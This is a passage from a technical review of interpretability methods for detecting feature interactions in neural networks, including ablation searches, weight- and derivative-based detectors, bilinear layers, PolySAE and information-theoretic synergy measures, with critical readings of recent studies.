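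The lists contained only interactions that SPEX had found. SPEX doesn't assume hierarchy, so the result isn't circular. But its decoder identifies small sets of features more reliably than large ones and isn't designed to find sets of more than five, so it is most likely to miss lone high-order interactions. The explanations predicted more than 90% of the variance for these examples, which limits how much could be missing. The test did not include the two question-answering datasets, where SPEX left at least a third of the variance unexplained.

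### Attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to analyse their ablations of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They studied three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. They used 231 history questions from the MMLU benchmark, the first 120 for fitting and the other 111 for testing.

For each group, they kept 5,000 random subsets of heads in turn and measured the model's accuracy on the 120 fitting questions with each one. This took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They fitted ProxySPEX and a single-effects LASSO to the results and used each fit to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. A third method drew 5,000 random subsets of the required size and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the fitting questions.

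The heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by either alternative, in all three groups and at all three levels. In a 2026 summary, Butler and colleagues add that this pruning can raise accuracy above the full model's. With 111 test questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the consistent ordering is better evidence than any single difference in accuracy. The comparison shows that interactions help to choose heads, but a LASSO with all 4,560 pairs might have done as well.

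The fitted coefficients also showed how the variance divided among single effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Single effects dominated in the first three layers. Interactions accounted for a larger share in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions among heads in the same layer. Only about a third of the pairs in a group belong to a single layer, so the number of combinations doesn't explain this.

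Part of the within-layer share may come from the ablation procedure. After setting heads to zero, Butler and colleagues multiplied the combined output of each layer's heads by the inverse of the fraction of heads kept. When 16 of 32 heads remain, the factor is 2, and removing one more raises it to 2.13 for the other 15. The effect of each head therefore depends on how many others in its layer are present, even if the heads don't otherwise interact. Butler and colleagues also rescaled the early layers, where interactions were small, so rescaling probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

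Ma and colleagues found the opposite pattern for SAE features, whose effects were usually closer to additive in later layers. The two studies used different units and measured different outputs. Because accuracy is a coarse measure, heads can interact in their effects on accuracy even when their effects on the logits are additive.

### Why a greedy tree misses parity

A tree begins to build an interaction when one of the features involved changes the average output. In three-way parity, no single feature or pair of features changes the average, so the first two splits provide no gain and only the third separates the zeros from the ones.

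With a limited number of runs, chance differences decide the first splits. Given 1,000 features, the first two splits along a branch will both use features from the triple about six times in a million.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that this weakness is general. It considers independent features, each present half the time, and an output that depends on only a few of them. In this setting, the standard greedy tree algorithm, CART, learns well in high dimensions almost exactly when the merged-staircase property holds, meaning that the feature sets with nonzero Fourier coefficients can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature to those already covered. Without this property, random forests and other ensembles of greedily grown trees also fail.

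Simulations by Butler and colleagues support this. They constructed functions from ten parities, each on five randomly chosen features, with no smaller terms. Boosted trees fitted these functions poorly. When the functions also included terms for every subset of each five-feature set, boosted trees did far better than LASSO, random forests or a small neural network.

A tree can detect parity if the sampled subsets keep more than half of the features. For a five-way parity, the effects of single features account for about 1.5% of the variance when three quarters of the features are kept, and about a third when 90% are kept. Keeping more features moves the zero point, as Bien and colleagues describe. The standard form of ProxySPEX doesn't benefit from this shift because it draws all subsets with equal probability.

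### Whether training produces lone parities

The blind spot matters less if trained networks rarely contain large interactions without smaller ones. Most of the relevant theory concerns how the correct answer depends on a network's training inputs, so it applies more directly to input words than to attention heads. Even for words, it doesn't directly cover how a network responds to masked text it never saw in training.

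Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two functions of 30 inputs, each equal to +1 or −1. One was the product of ten inputs, which is a ten-way parity. The other was a staircase that leads up to the same product:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

A five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of size. With the same settings, it learned nothing useful about the lone parity. The paper also proves that networks can learn such staircases in polynomial time, but the proof is for networks with sparse random connections and squared activations, trained one neuron at a time.

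A year later, *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gave a nearly exact condition for learning in a more ordinary network. The result covers very wide two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps from batches of examples. The inputs are independent and balanced, and only a fixed number of them matter. If the number of examples can grow only in proportion to the number of inputs, the merged-staircase property is necessary for learning. It is also sufficient, except for rare choices of coefficients that cancel exactly.

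This condition is looser than the hierarchy that the Direct Subset Rate measures. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ satisfies it because the single effects cover all four inputs. A search that extends only interacting pairs would miss the four-way term, since there are no such pairs.

With more training, networks can also learn functions that break the condition. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a function as the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly as n^(L−1) for n inputs and a leap of L, or as n if L is 1. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 inputs, a staircase (leap 1) would take about a thousand steps and a single four-way parity (leap 4) about a billion. They prove a version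 of this only for some functions of normally distributed inputs, learned by two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD.

One of their experiments shows that training doesn't guarantee hierarchy. The target had a single-input effect and parities of 5, 9 and 14 inputs, each containing the one before. A network with 100 inputs learned all four terms, with long plateaus in between. Removing one input from any of the three parities doesn't produce another term in the target, so each parity would score zero on the Direct Subset Rate.

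Networks can learn small parities without smaller interactions to build on. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of network, including simplified transformers, on single parities of two to four inputs out of 10 to 30. For at least one learning rate, every kind learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials, although the transformers needed larger batches. The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly, but the weights for the relevant inputs were already growing during the plateau.

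Parities quickly become harder to learn as they include more inputs. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound for noisy gradient descent on any architecture, in which the number of computational steps grows at least as fast as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, the number of inputs in the parity. For ordinary fully connected networks, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a more precise rate of n^(k−1) steps as a conjecture, proved only under specific assumptions. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that gradient descent can take more than polynomially many steps even without bad local minima, which are points where training gets stuck because every small change makes the error worse.

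The type of network also matters. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (plain networks without attention) on parities of about half their inputs. The transformers had difficulty with large parities even with many examples, while the perceptrons improved steadily with more data. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

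All of these results assume balanced inputs, but Barak and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned parities efficiently from unbalanced ones. Training on natural text, where most words are absent from most sentences, could therefore produce parities that show no smaller interactions in an ablation test that keeps half the words.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a separate reason to expect few very large parities. For a function whose output is always +1 or −1, it defines sensitivity as the average number of inputs that would change the output if reversed. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes a function whose sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input, a tiny random change to its weights substantially alters the output on long inputs. Such transformers are isolated points among all possible weight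 settings, which helps explain why training seldom reaches them.

In their experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 tokens, the weights for computing the parity of the whole input became steadily more fragile as the inputs got longer, but those for computing the majority hardly did. The parity of five words has a sensitivity of 5 however long the text is, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem covers transformer encoders, in which each token can attend to all the others, while most current language models let tokens attend only to earlier ones. The theorem also describes only which weights are fragile, not how training moves between them.

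The obstacle disappears when a transformer can write down intermediate results. Hahn and Rofin trained one to output a running parity after each input, so each step combined only the previous result and one new input. The weights remained stable even for inputs of about 300 tokens. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers could therefore compute a parity of many words through successive two-way interactions. Someone who ablated the words and recorded only the final answer would see one interaction of very high order and no smaller interactions among the same words.

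## Reading interactions from weights and derivatives

The searches described so far use only a model's outputs, but its weights also show where features can interact. Features interact only if their signals meet at a nonlinearity, because adding signals never creates an interaction. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, prove this for feedforward networks, which pass signals through a fixed sequence of layers. Suppose each unit in the last hidden layer depends on at most two of the features A, B and C. The output is a weighted sum of these units, so it has no three-way interaction among A, B and C, because each term in the sum leaves out at least one of them.

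Tsang and colleagues count a set as interacting whenever the output isn't a sum of this kind. For on/off features, the set's alternating difference must be nonzero on at least one background. This definition guarantees hierarchy, meaning that every subset of an interacting set also interacts. However, the pairs in three-way parity interact even though their differences average to zero, so a search that measures averages can't rely on this hierarchy.

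Features that feed into the same hidden unit don't necessarily interact in the network's output, because later layers can cancel the interaction. For example, if u is a weighted sum of features, then max(0, u) − max(0, −u) equals u, which is additive in those features.

### Neural Interaction Detection

In most trained networks every weight is nonzero, so every input reaches every unit and the wiring alone excludes nothing. Neural Interaction Detection (NID), the method that Tsang and colleagues built on their proof, uses the sizes of the weights instead. At each unit in the first hidden layer, it gives a set of inputs the score

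score = z × (smallest absolute weight among the set's members)

The factor z is the product of the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, summed over all paths. For common activation functions, the output can't change by more than z when the unit changes by 1.

Suppose a unit gives "never" a weight of 2, "fails" 1.5, "impress" 0.4 and "acting" 0.1. Its two paths to the output have strengths 2 and −1, so z is 3. NID sorts the inputs by weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on:

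- "never" and "fails" score 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.
- Adding "impress" lowers the score to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.
- Adding "acting" lowers it to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

NID repeats this at every first-layer unit and adds up each set's scores. With 140 units and 1,000 inputs, there are at most 139,860 candidate sets of all sizes, and scoring them takes no model runs.

The smallest weight is a sensible choice because an input with zero weight can't interact at that unit. Tsang and colleagues also fitted a quadratic function to a rectifying unit with two inputs. The coefficient of the inputs' product was always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight.

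In tests on ten synthetic functions, NID ranked an interacting pair above a non-interacting one 92% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the best alternative, a much slower tree-based method. In a test with 1,000 inputs and 950 interacting pairs, NID did so 98.4% of the time. But nearly half a million pairs didn't interact, so on average about 8,000 of them still ranked above any given interacting pair.

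NID is less reliable at distinguishing one large interaction from several small ones. It often reports x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ as a single three-way interaction, an error that also affects the L-score.

The NID score also ignores the unit's threshold. With on/off inputs, max(0, 2·never + 1.5·fails) is exactly additive because the sum inside the brackets cannot be negative. Subtracting 2 inside the brackets turns the unit into an AND gate with a pairwise difference of 1.5, but NID gives both units the same score. The synthetic inputs mostly ranged from −1 to 1, which makes a unit more likely to cross its threshold.

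### Why the method doesn't carry over to transformers

NID detects interactions only between features that combine in the first hidden layer. If one first-layer unit takes A as input, another takes B, and a second-layer unit combines them, NID gives the pair a score of zero. Residual connections make such later combinations common because they carry features past the early layers unchanged.

The path score also becomes less reliable in deeper networks. Because it sums absolute values, it counts paths that cancel as if they reinforced each other. For 1,000 equally strong paths with random signs, the sum of absolute values is about 32 times the typical size of the true sum, and further layers can multiply this error.

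Attention causes a more basic problem, because the weight that connects one token to another depends on the input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that NID doesn't apply to self-attention. They also object that NID can give different interactions for two networks that compute the same function but have different first layers.

*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea from the first layer to all layers. The method adds a network's connections one at a time, from strongest to weakest. It records the weight at which a set of inputs first connects to the output without any other input, and the weight at which another input joins. The set's score is the difference between the two weights. The method still needs fixed weights between units.

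In a transformer, the wiring rules out few interactions because nearly every component reads from the same residual stream. The wiring is most informative near the output. For example, two heads in the final layer can interact only through that layer's neurons, the last normalisation step and the scale of the output.

### Mixed derivatives

Derivatives can be calculated for attention as easily as for any other smooth operation. The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ measures how fast the effect of feature i changes as feature j increases. If the two features only add, it is zero everywhere. If 0 means absent and 1 means present, the pairwise difference is the integral of this derivative:

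Δ = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) dxᵢ dxⱼ

A derivative at one point can differ greatly from this integral. In the smooth three-way AND from earlier, σ(10(u − 2.5)), u is the number of features present. With the third feature present, the pairwise difference for the other two is 0.98. Their mixed derivative is nearly zero when those two are absent, because the curve is flat there. When all three are present, it is −0.66, which has the wrong sign, because the curve is levelling off.

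Higher-order interactions can be absent from the second derivatives. For example, three-way parity can be written as x₁x₂x₃, where each variable is +1 if its feature is present and −1 if it is absent. When all three variables are 0, halfway between the two states, every first and second derivative is zero, and only the third derivative shows the interaction. If each feature is present half the time, a researcher who replaces features with their averages starts from this point.

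Second derivatives also miss interactions in networks built only from rectifying units and linear steps. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. All the interaction happens at the boundaries between the linear pieces, where these derivatives are undefined.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues reduce these problems by averaging along a path. They start from Integrated Gradients, which gives each feature a score by averaging its gradient on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. They then apply the same procedure to the scores themselves, to find how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i:

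Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) dα dβ

The derivative is evaluated at points on the path, given by x′ + αβ(x − x′). For networks with rectifying units, Janizek and colleagues first replace each unit with a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining. A smoother approximation requires fewer points but matches the original network less closely. Janizek and colleagues typically needed well under 300 points.

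In one test, a network computed the parity of two features, and its output was flat at all four combinations of their values, so the ordinary second derivatives were zero there. Integrated Hessians still found a strong negative interaction when both features were present. For the smooth three-way AND, the method gives each pair a correctly positive score of about +0.09.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), but they don't isolate synergy as Möbius coefficients do. For the product x₁x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, each feature gets a score of 1/4 and the pair gets 1/2 in total. The Möbius coefficients are 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair.

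Janizek and colleagues found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, which correctly classified the review "this movie was not bad" as positive. They also found positive interactions among the adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". These adjectives are redundant, so each adds less negativity when the others are present.

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) extends the method to triples by applying the procedure three times. This could detect parity at its midpoint, but it brings back the problem of testing every triple.

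### One feature against all the others

The matrix of all second derivatives is called the Hessian, H. Computing all of H takes a lot of compute for a large model, but multiplying it by a single vector v takes little. Zhang and Wang describe how to find this product by computing the gradient g and then differentiating the single number g·v. This takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

If v is the change δᵢ that ablation makes to feature i, the product Hδᵢ covers feature i's interactions with all the others. The second-order estimate of its interaction with feature j is δⱼ·(Hδᵢ). One product per feature covers every pair, so 1,000 features need 1,000 products. The number of products would have to grow with the square of the number of components, as Zhang and Wang say it would, only if each pair got its own product.

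Zhang and Wang used Hessian-vector products to correct the estimated effects of single components, not to find interacting pairs, but their results show how reliable second derivatives are in transformers. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the change into five parts and recalculates the derivatives for each.

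| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The one-step correction doubled the error in Pythia-410M because the activation moved too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. Even five steps barely helped on factual recall in Llama. Ranking pairs with one Hessian-vector product per feature is therefore best for choosing candidates for exact ablation, and it will miss some pairs.

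*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) includes second derivatives in its scores for a language model's input tokens, but it reports one score per token instead of a list of interacting pairs. *H-Sets* (2026) uses second derivatives to find interacting pairs in image classifiers, then builds larger sets from those pairs. According to the paper, the Hessian can underestimate interactions in some regions and isn't suitable for scoring their importance.

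### Archipelago's two backgrounds

Flat regions and sharp corners don't matter if the researcher computes the pairwise difference itself. The difficulty is then the number of backgrounds. Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu introduced in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), uses only two: every other feature present, and every other feature absent. For on/off features, a pair's score is

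½ [(Δ with all others present)² + (Δ with all others absent)²]

Squaring the differences stops opposite signs from cancelling, so each pair in three-way parity scores 4. The score still misses the interactions in majority of five, because each pair's difference is zero on both backgrounds.

The method excludes such cases by assuming that no interaction among more than three features requires some to be present and others absent. Tsang and colleagues argue that a blank token is unlikely to have a special interaction with real words. This is plausible for masked words, but a head or SAE feature may matter because another is inactive.

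Archipelago ranked the pairs perfectly on four synthetic functions with 40 features, while NID did little better than chance on three of them. But Tsang and colleagues designed these functions to suit the two backgrounds. They also tested the language model BERT and an image classifier, where adding random backgrounds changed the list of strongest pairs only slightly. That supports the shortcut for common interactions, though a few random backgrounds would rarely reveal an interaction that needs an unusual combination of features.

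The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features, to about 1,600 for 40 features and a million for 1,000. To find larger sets, Archipelago merges pairs that share a feature, so A–B and B–C become A–B–C whether or not all three interact jointly.

### Bilinear layers

Some networks make their interactions explicit. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, with no other nonlinearity. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for an input x, the layer's output in any chosen direction is xᵀQx, where the weights alone determine the symmetric matrix Q.

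Suppose the input is a sum of SAE contributions aᵢdᵢ. The interaction between features i and j is then exactly

2aᵢaⱼ(dᵢᵀQdⱼ)

It is the same on every background, and no interaction within the layer involves more than two features. A researcher can calculate the part in brackets for every pair without running the model.

Pearce and colleagues used this to study a six-layer transformer they had trained on simple stories. One output feature activated on negations such as "not" and promoted positive words. Negation features and negative-sentiment features interacted strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so the layer needed both, as in an AND gate.

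Two patterns in Q largely explain how the gate works. If a is the strength of the negation and b that of the negative sentiment, the layer in effect computes

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

The squares cancel when only one of the two input features is present, but the first square is larger when both are present. An approximation from the top two patterns correlated at 0.66 with the output feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand, but they report correlations above 0.75 for most output features in three models, measured only where the feature was active.

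The exact formula covers one layer. An SAE feature in the output also has its own threshold, which can create further interactions, and stacking layers creates many more. Ten bilinear layers can produce products of 1,024 inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use a bilinear form of attention that multiplies up to five input values in a single layer. A deep network's full table of coefficients is too large to write out, but their method can compare two networks without it. It detected a hidden trigger in an image classifier from the classifier's weights alone. The comparison shows that the networks' functions differ, but it doesn't identify which features interact.

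Most current language models aren't bilinear, so researchers can't apply the formula to them directly. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers performed as well as standard ones given the same training time and slightly worse given the same amount of data. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works that use this kind of mathematics for interpretability. One of them, TensorLens, describes a whole standard transformer as a single table of coefficients, but the table changes with every input.

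### PolySAE and interactions in the decoder

PolySAE puts the interactions in the dictionary instead of the model. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual SAE encoder and add products of feature strengths to the decoder:

x = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ + Σ aᵢaⱼpᵢⱼ + Σ aᵢaⱼaₖqᵢⱼₖ + e

PolySAE gives each pair of features its own direction pᵢⱼ and each triple its own direction qᵢⱼₖ. Its dictionaries have 16,384 features and so about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have separate weights. PolySAE therefore represents each feature with a list of about 64 numbers, multiplies the lists of the features involved, and converts the result to a direction with a shared matrix. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

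In one example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature combine to represent Starbucks. Across four language models, single PolySAE features were on average about 8% better than ordinary SAE features at identifying properties of a text, such as its language or topic.

With the products, reconstruction error was higher than an ordinary SAE's in seven of twelve comparisons and lower in three. The products may allow simpler features, but these results don't show that ordinary SAEs miss much of the activation by leaving them out.

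The learned interaction strengths had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often two features occurred together, so they don't simply copy co-occurrence. But random strengths would also give a correlation near zero. A language model rated 12% of 70,000 tested pairs as highly interpretable, though how much this means depends on how many random pairs would get the same rating.

The decoder's product term aᵢaⱼpᵢⱼ describes what the activation contains when both features are active. It doesn't establish synergy in the model's later computation, because later layers might ignore the direction pᵢⱼ. Features that only add in the activation can still interact in later layers, and Ma and colleagues measure those later interactions with their additivity residual.

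Koromilas and colleagues tested effects on GPT-2's output by adding dᵢ + dⱼ to the activation, without the pair's own direction. For 27 combined concepts, this made the intended word more likely than with no intervention, and it worked better than ordinary SAE directions for 21 of them. The result supports PolySAE's single-feature directions but is not evidence for its interaction terms. A researcher could test a pair's interaction term by subtracting aᵢaⱼpᵢⱼ, leaving both single contributions in place, and measuring how the output changes.

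## Synergy measured as information, and how it differs from joint effect

Information theory offers a definition of synergy that doesn't require changing the network. A researcher records the activity of several parts over many inputs and calculates how well those records predict some target, such as the output. Two parts are synergistic in this sense if together they give information about the target that neither gives alone.

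The basic quantity is entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. Unlike a pairwise difference, it doesn't depend on the scale of the output. Converting probabilities to logits leaves it unchanged, because different probabilities give different logits.

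### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition (PID). It divides the information that two sources, A and B, carry about a target Y into four parts:

- I(A;Y) = redundant + unique to A
- I(B;Y) = redundant + unique to B
- I(A,B;Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

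The standard example of synergy is XOR, or two-input parity. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Whatever the value of A, Y is 1 half the time, so I(A;Y) is 0, and the same is true of B. Together the two inputs determine Y, so I(A,B;Y) is 1 bit. If no part can be negative, the redundant and unique parts must all be zero, so the whole bit is synergy.

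Most cases aren't so simple, because three equations can't determine four unknowns. Someone has to define one of the parts first, and most researchers define redundancy. The synergy is then

synergy = I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) − I(B;Y) + redundancy

Any overestimate of redundancy therefore raises the synergy by the same amount. Williams and Beer look at each value of the target, take the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B give about that value, and average the results. A simpler version takes the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y). The two versions agree in all the examples below, so "the minimum rule" refers to both.

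### Why the full decomposition stops at about five sources

With more sources, information can be redundant between groups as well as between individuals, as when a fact is available either from A alone or from B and C together. Information from two sources splits into 4 parts, from three into 18, from four into 166, from five into 7,579 and from six into about 7.8 million. These counts follow the Dedekind numbers, which mathematicians knew only up to the ninth in 2024, according to *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024). *The Fast Möbius Transform* (Jansma, Mediano and Rosas, 2024) introduced a faster algorithm that made it possible to analyse five bands of brain activity. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) still describes six or more sources as intractable.

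Researchers who study larger systems use shortcuts. They can decompose every pair separately and average the scores, or do the same for triplets, which they have to sample when there are too many. Another option is a single summary number, the O-information, from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*. For n variables it is

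Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all except Xⱼ)]

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. Three copies of one fair bit have Ω = +1. The two inputs and the output of an XOR have Ω = 1 × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. Ω is zero for any two variables, so it responds only to dependence beyond pairs.

The O-information needs only 2n + 1 entropies, or 2,001 for 1,000 features, but it gives only the net balance of redundancy and synergy. If six variables consist of three copies of one bit and a separate XOR, the copies contribute +1 and the XOR contributes −1, so the total is 0, the same as for six unrelated variables. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) gives the same warning about values near zero. About half of the entropies also involve all or nearly all of the variables. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex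 Systems* (2026) notes that estimating such quantities from data requires estimating probability densities or assuming a distribution, usually a normal one.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used the pairwise shortcut on attention heads. They gave language models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. At every token they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which produced a time series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

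For each pair of heads, they then measured how well the pair's current values predicted its values at the next token. Integrated information decomposition, an extension of PID to time series, divides this predictive information into 16 parts according to how the two heads carry it at each of the two moments. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of these parts. Persistent synergy is information that only the two heads together carry at both moments, and persistent redundancy is information that each head carries at both moments. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

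Heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were expert modules instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it.

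Switching off units in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. In a second test, adding random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to randomly chosen heads. Adding noise to the redundant heads lowered accuracy the least.

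The fine-tuning experiment updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five training runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher MATH accuracy than training a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations across runs, and higher than training the redundant half, by about 5.0. With five runs per group, a difference of 1.4 only just passes the usual 5% significance threshold. Under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from worked solutions, the three choices didn't differ significantly.

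These experiments support the claim that the high-ranking heads are important. They don't establish that synergy is the reason, because the ranking closely follows depth. The random heads came from the whole model, so the experiments also compare middle layers with all layers. Choosing random heads from the same layers as the high-ranking ones would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

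### Negative triples in a free-energy study

In May 2026, a second study of attention heads seemed to find the opposite of synergy. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) treats each head as an agent that minimises its "free energy", a quantity from theories of inference. Under several simplifying assumptions, the energy of a group of heads becomes its joint entropy. Bouchaffra then calculates Möbius coefficients from this entropy instead of the model's response. Every triple of heads had a negative coefficient in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT and in TinyLlama, which Bouchaffra interprets as higher-order redundancy.

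The approximation fixes some of the signs in advance. Jansma shows that applying the Möbius calculation to entropies gives mutual information, up to a sign. With Bouchaffra's choice of sign, the term for any two heads A and B is H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), which can't be negative. Only the terms for triples could have been either positive or negative.

The triples have a different problem, which is too little data. For each of 500 mathematics questions, Bouchaffra recorded the sequence of positions to which a head attended most. When the sequences are long, nearly every question produces a different sequence. If all 500 are different, the estimated entropy for one head is ln 500, or 6.215. The estimate is the same for two or three heads together, because 500 samples can't give a higher one. The pair term is then 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215, and the triple term is −6.215. Bouchaffra reports a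 pair term of 6.215 for almost every pair in BERT.

The GPT-2 results fit the same explanation. Head 1 in the first layer has a lower entropy than the others. If all the joint entropies are at the ceiling, the score for every pair that includes head 1 should equal head 1's entropy, and the score for every triple that includes it should be minus that amount. The lowest pairs score about 5.4, and the triple of heads 0, 1 and 2 scores −5.403. Three unrelated heads with equally varied sequences would produce the same signs, so the negative triples aren't evidence of redundancy.

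Bouchaffra also used the scores to prune GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. But the pruning score uses only single and pair terms, so this result doesn't support the finding about triples. If the joint entropies are at the ceiling in every layer, the score ranks the heads within a layer only by how varied their own attention is.

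### The case for a common standard

Riedl and Rosas argue that all claims of synergy in AI should use information decomposition as their shared framework. Rosas also worked on the synergistic-core study. They point out that "synergy" currently refers to interactions between attention heads, gains from combining several AI agents, and people and AI succeeding together where each fails alone. Without a common definition, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, a criterion that could prove a claim wrong.

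Riedl and Rosas see simpler measures as partial views of the same decomposition and don't want to replace them. They argue that a measure such as mutual information can't by itself separate synergy from redundancy. They also make a prediction about networks that memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to generalise. The O-information of such a network's internal activity should change from positive to negative during that jump, and they would count a smooth drift as evidence against their account.

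### Comparing information with joint effects

Five small functions show how far informational synergy can differ from a joint effect. A and B are independent fair bits, and A gives as much information about the output as B does. The last column is the pairwise difference used in earlier sections.

| Output | Bits from A alone | Bits from both | Synergy if redundancy is zero | Synergy by the minimum rule | Pairwise difference |
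|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.50 | +1 |
| OR | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Sum, A + B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy, 2A + B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum of A and B is additive by definition, yet it has at least half a bit of synergy under any definition that doesn't allow negative redundancy. B alone gives half a bit about the sum, but a full bit once A is known. AND and OR have identical information scores, because swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns one into the other, but their pairwise differences have opposite signs. Jansma shows more generally that entropy-based measures can't distinguish all two-input logic gates, but interactions measured from two opposite backgrounds can.

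The best-known objection to the minimum rule is the copy, an output that passes on both input bits. The output 2A + B does this because it has a different value for each combination of inputs. A and B each give 1 bit about every output value, so the minimum rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though A and B are independent and give different information. The synergy is then 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit, although the output only copies its inputs. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) varied the two inputs from independent to identical and found that the minimum rule gave the same redundancy throughout.

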